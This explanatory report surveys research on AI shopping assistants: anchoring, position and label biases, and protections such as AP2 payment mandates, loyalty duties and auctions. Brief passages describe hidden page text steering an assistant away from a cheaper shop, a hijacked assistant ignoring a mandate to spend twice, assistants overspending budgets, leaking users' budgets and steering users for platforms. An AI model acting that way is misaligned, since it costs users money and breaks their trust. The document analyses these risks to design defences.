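A first offer can also influence the price even when an assistant doesn't accept it. In *MERIT*'s tests, a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a market where agents post offers to buy or sell. After one side made the first offer, agents on the other side set their own opening offers close to it, even though the rules allowed them to start much further away.

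A merchant can take advantage of an assistant that doesn't wait for other offers simply by answering immediately with a high price. The merchant doesn't have to lie or learn the buyer's budget. A sandwich attacker also profits from acting first, but it needs a particular place in a block.

### What stronger models still get wrong

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) compared earlier and later shopping agents from three model families. The later ones made fewer mistakes on simple choices, but they still strongly favored certain positions on the page, and these preferences varied between versions. A shop that benefits from where its products appear may lose that advantage when the model changes, but it can run new tests and move its products.

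Work from late 2026 suggests that AI assistants still prefer early options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias toward the first option. Because of the Microsoft result, *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for order effects before it draws conclusions about the model's preferences. Without that test, an assistant that always picks the first hotel could seem to prefer whichever brand was listed first.

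*A Cue's Hidden Price* also measures persuasive wording by the extra price it can offset. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to choose an unlabeled $20 lamp or the same lamp at $22 with a "bestseller" label. The label is then worth $2 to the seller. A label can offset a large price difference simply because an assistant gives little weight to price, so the paper doesn't rank the models by how easily labels sway them.

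Sellers' agents may find such wording without help. In *Toolflation* (2026), groups of ten sellers competed to have their software tools chosen by coding agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sellers' agents began rewriting their descriptions to attract AI buyers, which distorted the market. These buyers were much stronger than the models in the Microsoft experiment, though choosing software tools differs from shopping for a household.

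AI assistants make some mistakes because they don't check enough products. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, Nordqvist (2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University with eight models. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect each product. Even a more capable model can't compare package sizes it hasn't checked, but it may be better at judging when checking is worthwhile.

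Greater capability therefore seems to help an assistant most when the evidence of a trick is in front of it, as with a false instruction or an absurd discount. It helps less with a careful copy of a real shop, because the assistant has to look for evidence elsewhere. No one has shown that greater capability stops assistants from settling early.

A more capable assistant could even leak more from its description of the customer. Alavi and Nozari argue that an assistant reveals more the more faithfully it acts like the person it represents. But they tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger assistant might also be better at asking the same neutral questions whether the customer is a student or an audiophile.

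## Protecting people who use weak assistants

Each protection for blockchain orders has a rough counterpart for AI assistants, but most of the counterparts have no record with real shoppers yet.

| Protection for orders | Counterpart for assistants | Evidence from real purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Slippage limit | Spending cap, signed mandate or approval step | Published standards, but no results on the prices people pay |
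| Private order flow | Hiding the budget and identity, or bargaining through an intermediary | None |
| Batch auctions and ordering rules | Posted prices, sealed bids, pooled purchases or one price for everyone | A long history among people, none with AI assistants |
| More capable trading software | A stronger or shared assistant | One small market among Anthropic's employees |

### How a mandate works

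In the experiments described earlier, assistants sometimes went over budgets that were set only by instructions to the model. A payment system that refused charges over the budget would have prevented all of this overspending, and two published standards now make such a system possible.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-checkable statements of what an assistant may buy and on what terms. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a checkout mandate, which covers the items and the shops, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. If the user won't be there to approve the purchase, both start "open", as lists of conditions, and the assistant later "closes" them for one order.

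In AP2's own example, an assistant buys a $199 pair of gold sneakers under a $200 cap:

1. The assistant drafts the open mandates. They allow one pair of those sneakers from one shop, for no more than $200, within the next hour.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's digital wallet, displays the terms. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. This program can't use a language model.
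3. The assistant fills a cart while the user is away. The shop signs the finished order, including the price of $199.
4. The assistant closes both mandates by signing them with its own key. Each contains a code calculated from the shop's order, so nobody can reuse it for a different order.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks that $199 is within the cap and that the shop is on the list. It then releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
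6. The shop checks the items against the checkout mandate and charges the token. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks, even at a company that otherwise communicates through a language model, so a seller can't use persuasion to get $201 accepted.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a simpler standard from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. According to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a request containing card details and an "allowance" returns a single-use token. The allowance sets a maximum amount, a currency, a shop, a checkout session and an expiry time, but has no field for the item or its quality.

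Both kinds of limit depend on shops taking part. UCP, a standard that connects assistants with shops, applies AP2's mandates only when both sides declare support for them.

### A bad purchase under a $200 cap

Suppose another shop sells the same sneakers for $140. The assistant never looked there, perhaps because hidden text on the first shop's page steered it away. The item, shop, amount and time all match the mandates, so every check passes and the user overpays by $59.

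AP2's designers expected this kind of failure. In their documentation, they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every language model as a potential attacker. If an assistant chooses poorly, the mandate's limits are supposed to keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

That bound is loose. When the going price is $140, a $200 cap is equivalent to a 30% slippage tolerance, while traders commonly use 0.5% or 1%. The user could have set a $150 cap only if they already knew roughly what the sneakers cost. A crypto wallet sets the limit relative to a quote, but AP2 has no standard condition for doing this.

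However, developers can add new conditions to AP2. Such a condition could cap the price at 5% above the lowest of three signed quotes from different shops. If the $140 shop had given one of the quotes, the cap would have been $147. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of condition, and it would work only if shops gave quotes to assistants that may buy elsewhere.

A cap on one purchase also doesn't fully prevent a second. Under AP2, the assistant must not approve another order under the same mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If a hijacked assistant ignored the rule and nobody else checked for overlapping orders, it could spend the $200 twice.

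AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists further limits, including a total budget, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. It defines the cap on a single purchase in cents, but one of its examples gives the cap as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who confused the units could set a cap 100 times too high or too low.

Users who don't want to delegate the final decision can approve the finished order themselves. This should catch the wrong size or an unfamiliar shop but wouldn't reveal the $140 offer. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that users may never see the options an agent rejected. They would require approval only for high-stakes purchases, because asking every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. An approval screen that also showed the two best alternatives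 might help more, but this too is untested.

Mandates are better suited to disputes over whether the user authorized a purchase. AP2 keeps the signed mandates and receipts as evidence of what each party saw. In a dispute over the overpriced sneakers, that evidence would probably count against the user, because it proves that they allowed the purchase.

### Keeping the budget and identity private

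AP2 hides a budget better than a public blockchain order hides its slippage tolerance. The $200 cap is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The checkout mandate, which the shop checks, has no standard field for a price limit. The shop also signs its price before the assistant presents the cap. But a shop that processes its own payments could still learn the cap and use it next time.

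This doesn't stop the assistant from revealing the budget in conversation, as it did in several experiments described earlier. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible remedy for some of these leaks. A job applicant may hesitate to ask about maternity leave because the question reveals something about them. If every applicant's agent had committed in advance to asking every permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about an applicant from any one question.

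Shopping assistants could do the same by asking about price, durability and technical specifications for every customer. The seller would then have to guess the customer's budget from the final choice and any haggling. There is no field evidence for this idea, and the extra questions would make conversations longer.

Hiding the customer's identity would make it harder to charge people different prices based on their past purchases. Shahidi and colleagues mention Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that owners wouldn't raise their prices. But shops want to know whom they are dealing with. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let a shop verify the user's identity, the company behind the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. This helps stop fraud, but it could also let the shop look up the user's purchase history. Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer short-lived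 credentials limited to a single task, which would reduce this risk if the credentials didn't name the user.

An intermediary can hide a customer from the shop, but it then knows everything the shop would have liked to know. Traders who send private orders on Ethereum face the same problem, but researchers can at least look for suspicious trades in public records. An assistant's conversations are private, so nobody outside the company that runs it can check them in the same way.

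Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from shop to shop, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers. A platform's agent may work better on its own site but may also steer people toward products that benefit the platform. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping uses people's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products. Genasci Smith and colleagues say Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

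Bringing your own agent doesn't fully solve this. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call the developers, advertisers and others who can influence an agent "shadow principals". Users may believe they alone control an agent that also serves these other parties.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a similar duty for companies that develop or operate AI agents, with at least four obligations:

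- Disclose referral fees and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
- Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because people also need time and skill to evaluate a conflict of interest, and an alternative if they dislike it. The duty would fall on companies because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They think courts are unlikely to create this duty from existing agency law, so Congress would have to pass a statute.

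Stocker and Lehr acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult. A user can't see that an agent passed over a cheaper hotel, and the loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but a company has little reason to look for its own disloyalty. A regulator could instead send identical shopping requests through different assistants and compare the results, as Anthropic did with its two models. Stocker and Lehr also call for better ways to measure the outcomes of bargaining between agents.

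Loyalty wouldn't make a weak assistant more skilled. The Haiku agents in Anthropic's market got worse prices, though nobody has suggested they were disloyal. A company could argue that it served the user faithfully with the model they paid for. Courts would then have to decide whether loyalty requires a better model or more computing time, and the four obligations don't settle this.

They also don't settle what happens when one company's model represents both the buyer and the seller. The first obligation might require the company to disclose its relationship with the shop. But a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense, so the company can't get the best price for both.

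The duty could also raise prices for users. Shahidi and colleagues expect some assistants to be free and supported by advertising, and a strict rule against steering would make that business less profitable. Paying more seems reasonable for honest advice about a mortgage, but some people may prefer a free assistant with clearly labeled advertisements for everyday shopping.

The proposal would start with healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist, so most shoppers wouldn't benefit at first. It is the only protection in this section that directly targets disloyalty. There is no field evidence on whether it works for AI agents.

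### Current consumer law

No US federal law deals specifically with AI agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and in 2024 it took action against several companies over exaggerated claims about their AI products. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, those cases concerned marketing, but the FTC has also used its unfairness powers against manipulative website designs, and that approach might extend to agents that steer users.

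FTC guidelines also require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that could affect their credibility. In theory, the guidelines should cover a shopping agent that earns commissions, but it isn't clear how regulators would apply them when the agent makes the purchase itself.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment and would have providers register with the FTC. State law is unsettled. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

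The European Union has more rules that could apply. Its Digital Markets Act bans designated platforms from favoring their own products, and a 2024 directive extends product liability to software. None of these laws sets a standard for how good a price an assistant must get.

### Rules that make clever bargaining less valuable

Batch auctions protect traders by changing the market instead of the order. Shops do something similar when they post one price for everyone. At a posted price of $1,100, the buyer in the earlier laptop example would pay $42 more than if o3 bargained for them, but $27 less than if Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

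A posted price also excludes some buyers. Someone who values the laptop at $1,050 doesn't buy it, even though the seller would have accepted $900. They might have agreed on a price by bargaining.

Stocker and Lehr worry that AI agents could replace posted prices with individual negotiations, in which bargaining power determines the price. People with weak assistants would then lose the protection that posted prices now give them.

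A buyer's assistant can use sealed bids to make shops compete. Suppose three shops would accept $900, $950 and $1,020 for the same laptop. Each submits one secret bid, and the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. Each shop's best strategy is to bid the lowest price it would accept, so the buyer pays $950 without haggling. That is less than o3 paid when it bargained with a single seller, although o3 could also have used each shop's offer to bargain down the others.

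The buyer's assistant could do slightly better by setting a maximum of $920, which the $900 shop would accept, but a maximum of $890 would leave the buyer with no laptop. The auction also depends on an honest auctioneer and shops that don't collude.

One-price clearing could work for laptops much as it does for tokens in a batch auction. Suppose five buyers would pay up to $1,200, $1,150, $1,080, $1,000 and $950, and five sellers would accept $900, $940, $980, $1,060 and $1,100. Three laptops would sell at any price between $1,000 and $1,060. At the midpoint, all three buyers pay $1,030, including the one willing to pay $1,200.

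As in the earlier batch-auction example, someone who knew everyone else's limits could still gain by misstating their own. The most anyone could gain here is about $30, compared with the $69 gap between the best and worst bargainers. This gain would usually shrink with more participants.

Buyers can also pool their purchases. Suppose a top assistant would save $69 on the laptop but cost $50 to run for one negotiation. A single buyer would gain $19. If 100 buyers shared one negotiation and got the same price, each would pay 50 cents and gain $68.50. The group would have to agree on a laptop and wait for enough people to join, and its organizer might secretly accept a commission from the seller.

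*The Coasean Singularity?* argues that AI agents could make better market designs practical, though it doesn't analyze these four rules. Its main example is the matching method used in Boston's newer school-choice system, which requires people to rank their options. Few people would rank thousands of jobs or apartments, but an assistant could do it from their plain-language description of what they want, as long as it understood them.

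### Which goods suit these rules

These rules work best for goods that many people buy and that a model number fully describes, such as new laptops, books and printer ink. An assistant then needs to know only what the user wants and the most they will pay.

Used cars, apartments and kitchen renovations are harder to standardize. Contractors can submit sealed bids for a renovation, but someone has to specify the work first. If a weak assistant forgets to include the wiring, its user may accept a low bid and then pay a lot to have the wiring added later.

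The same item can also be easier to sell than to buy. Shahidi and colleagues note that a home seller mainly weighs the price against the time to sell, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, neighborhood and future resale value. An auction could therefore give a weak assistant more protection when it sells a house than when it buys one.

Sellers can also make standard goods harder to compare. A shop could sell the laptop under its own model number or bundle it with a case, so no other offer matched it exactly. Shahidi and colleagues cite research showing that when products differ, easier searching can lead to higher and more varied prices. They also expect some firms to respond to capable agents by making prices harder to understand.

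### A stronger or shared assistant

Giving everyone a stronger assistant seems the simplest solution but may be difficult, even though software is cheap to copy. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be cheaper for this reason than human negotiators, who can charge a lot because the best ones are scarce. But if performance depends on computing power, people may pay more when more is at stake. The researchers also expect some companies to offer a limited free version alongside a paid one. If so, many people would still bargain with the weaker version.

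A better assistant can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose an upgrade costs $20 and moves the price by $40 in the user's favor if the other side hasn't upgraded. If both upgrade, the price returns to where it started and each has spent $20. Neither can safely drop the upgrade, because doing so would save $20 but lose $40 on the price. Stocker and Lehr warn that such an arms race would favor people and companies with more computing power, data and skills.

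However, the contest is only over how to divide the gains from a deal. An assistant that avoids a fake shop or chooses a phone contract that fits the user's habits is useful even when its opponent is more capable. It can also contact many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months, because running it costs little. A fairly weak assistant with ten offers may get a better price than a strong one with only one.

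A consumer group could train one assistant to bargain and spread the cost over a million members. But a seller's trick that worked on one member's assistant would probably work on the rest. The group could reduce this risk by changing the assistant regularly, but nobody appears to have tried the idea in a real market.

### Whether retailers let assistants in

Comparing shops is probably the best protection for someone buying standard goods with a weak assistant, but it depends on the shops giving the assistant access. A retailer can block an assistant, whereas a blockchain exchange generally accepts an order from any software that can send a valid transaction.

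Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* reported in November 2026 that some online retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. A year earlier, Amazon had changed the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may read. According to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*, ChatGPT could then no longer read the prices, specifications or reviews on Amazon's product pages.

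Parisi (2026) reported in early April that Amazon had also won a court order blocking the AI company Perplexity from its site, citing users' privacy and harm to its advertising business. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* says eBay is also moving to stop independent agents from completing purchases. The article argues that the real issue is control, although the companies cite security and user experience.

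Amazon's agent buys from other retailers' sites. Some retailers told The Information that Amazon seemed to be using bots to copy their product listings and had sometimes shown out-of-date information. Amazon says retailers can opt out.

Retailers have some legitimate reasons to be cautious about outside agents. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that agents often show the wrong prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). Shahidi and colleagues add that outside agents use a platform's data without paying to produce it. They suggest that platforms might charge for access, and that regulators might require platforms to work with rival agents. One of the paper's five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works at Amazon.

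The issue is becoming more pressing. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, after the release of agents such as Meta's Muse. Agents are still a small share of visitors, and Cheq has an interest in the figure because it sells a service that verifies agents.

Blocking harms weak assistants most when the blocked shop has the best price. If a site that bars outside agents sells the sneakers for $140, even a careful assistant may conclude that $199 is reasonable. The user can still check the site, but that is the work they had hoped to delegate.

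### Where the comparison with orders fails

A trader who swaps 10,000 USDC for ETH can compare the quote with prices on other exchanges and knows the minimum ETH the trade can return. A $200 cap limits what a shopper pays but doesn't guarantee what they receive, so they can lose the whole $200 if the shop is fake.

Shoppers have one advantage over blockchain traders, because they may be able to undo a bad purchase. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, stresses that blockchain transactions are irreversible, but someone who buys overpriced sneakers may be able to return them. The shop in AP2's example allows returns for 30 days. This helps only if the shopper notices the mistake in time and the shop is real.

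An assistant can also misunderstand its user. Shahidi and colleagues separate two causes: people can't fully describe what they want, and agents can misread what people do say. Someone who asks for "good hiking boots" may forget to mention their wide feet, or the assistant may take "good" to mean expensive. A pool doesn't have to interpret a trader's wishes, because the order specifies the token and the minimum amount.

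A searcher can move the price a trader gets but can't change the order's terms, whereas persuasion can lead to errors in the terms themselves. A seller can convince an assistant that the user needs the more expensive model, and the assistant may then ask the user to approve a higher limit. The user would see a reasonable explanation from software they trust, and the mandate they signed would be valid.

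Many of the things people bargain over have no market price. The seller of the broken folding bike in Anthropic's market could not have used a pool formula or a list of quotes to tell which of the two models' prices was fair.
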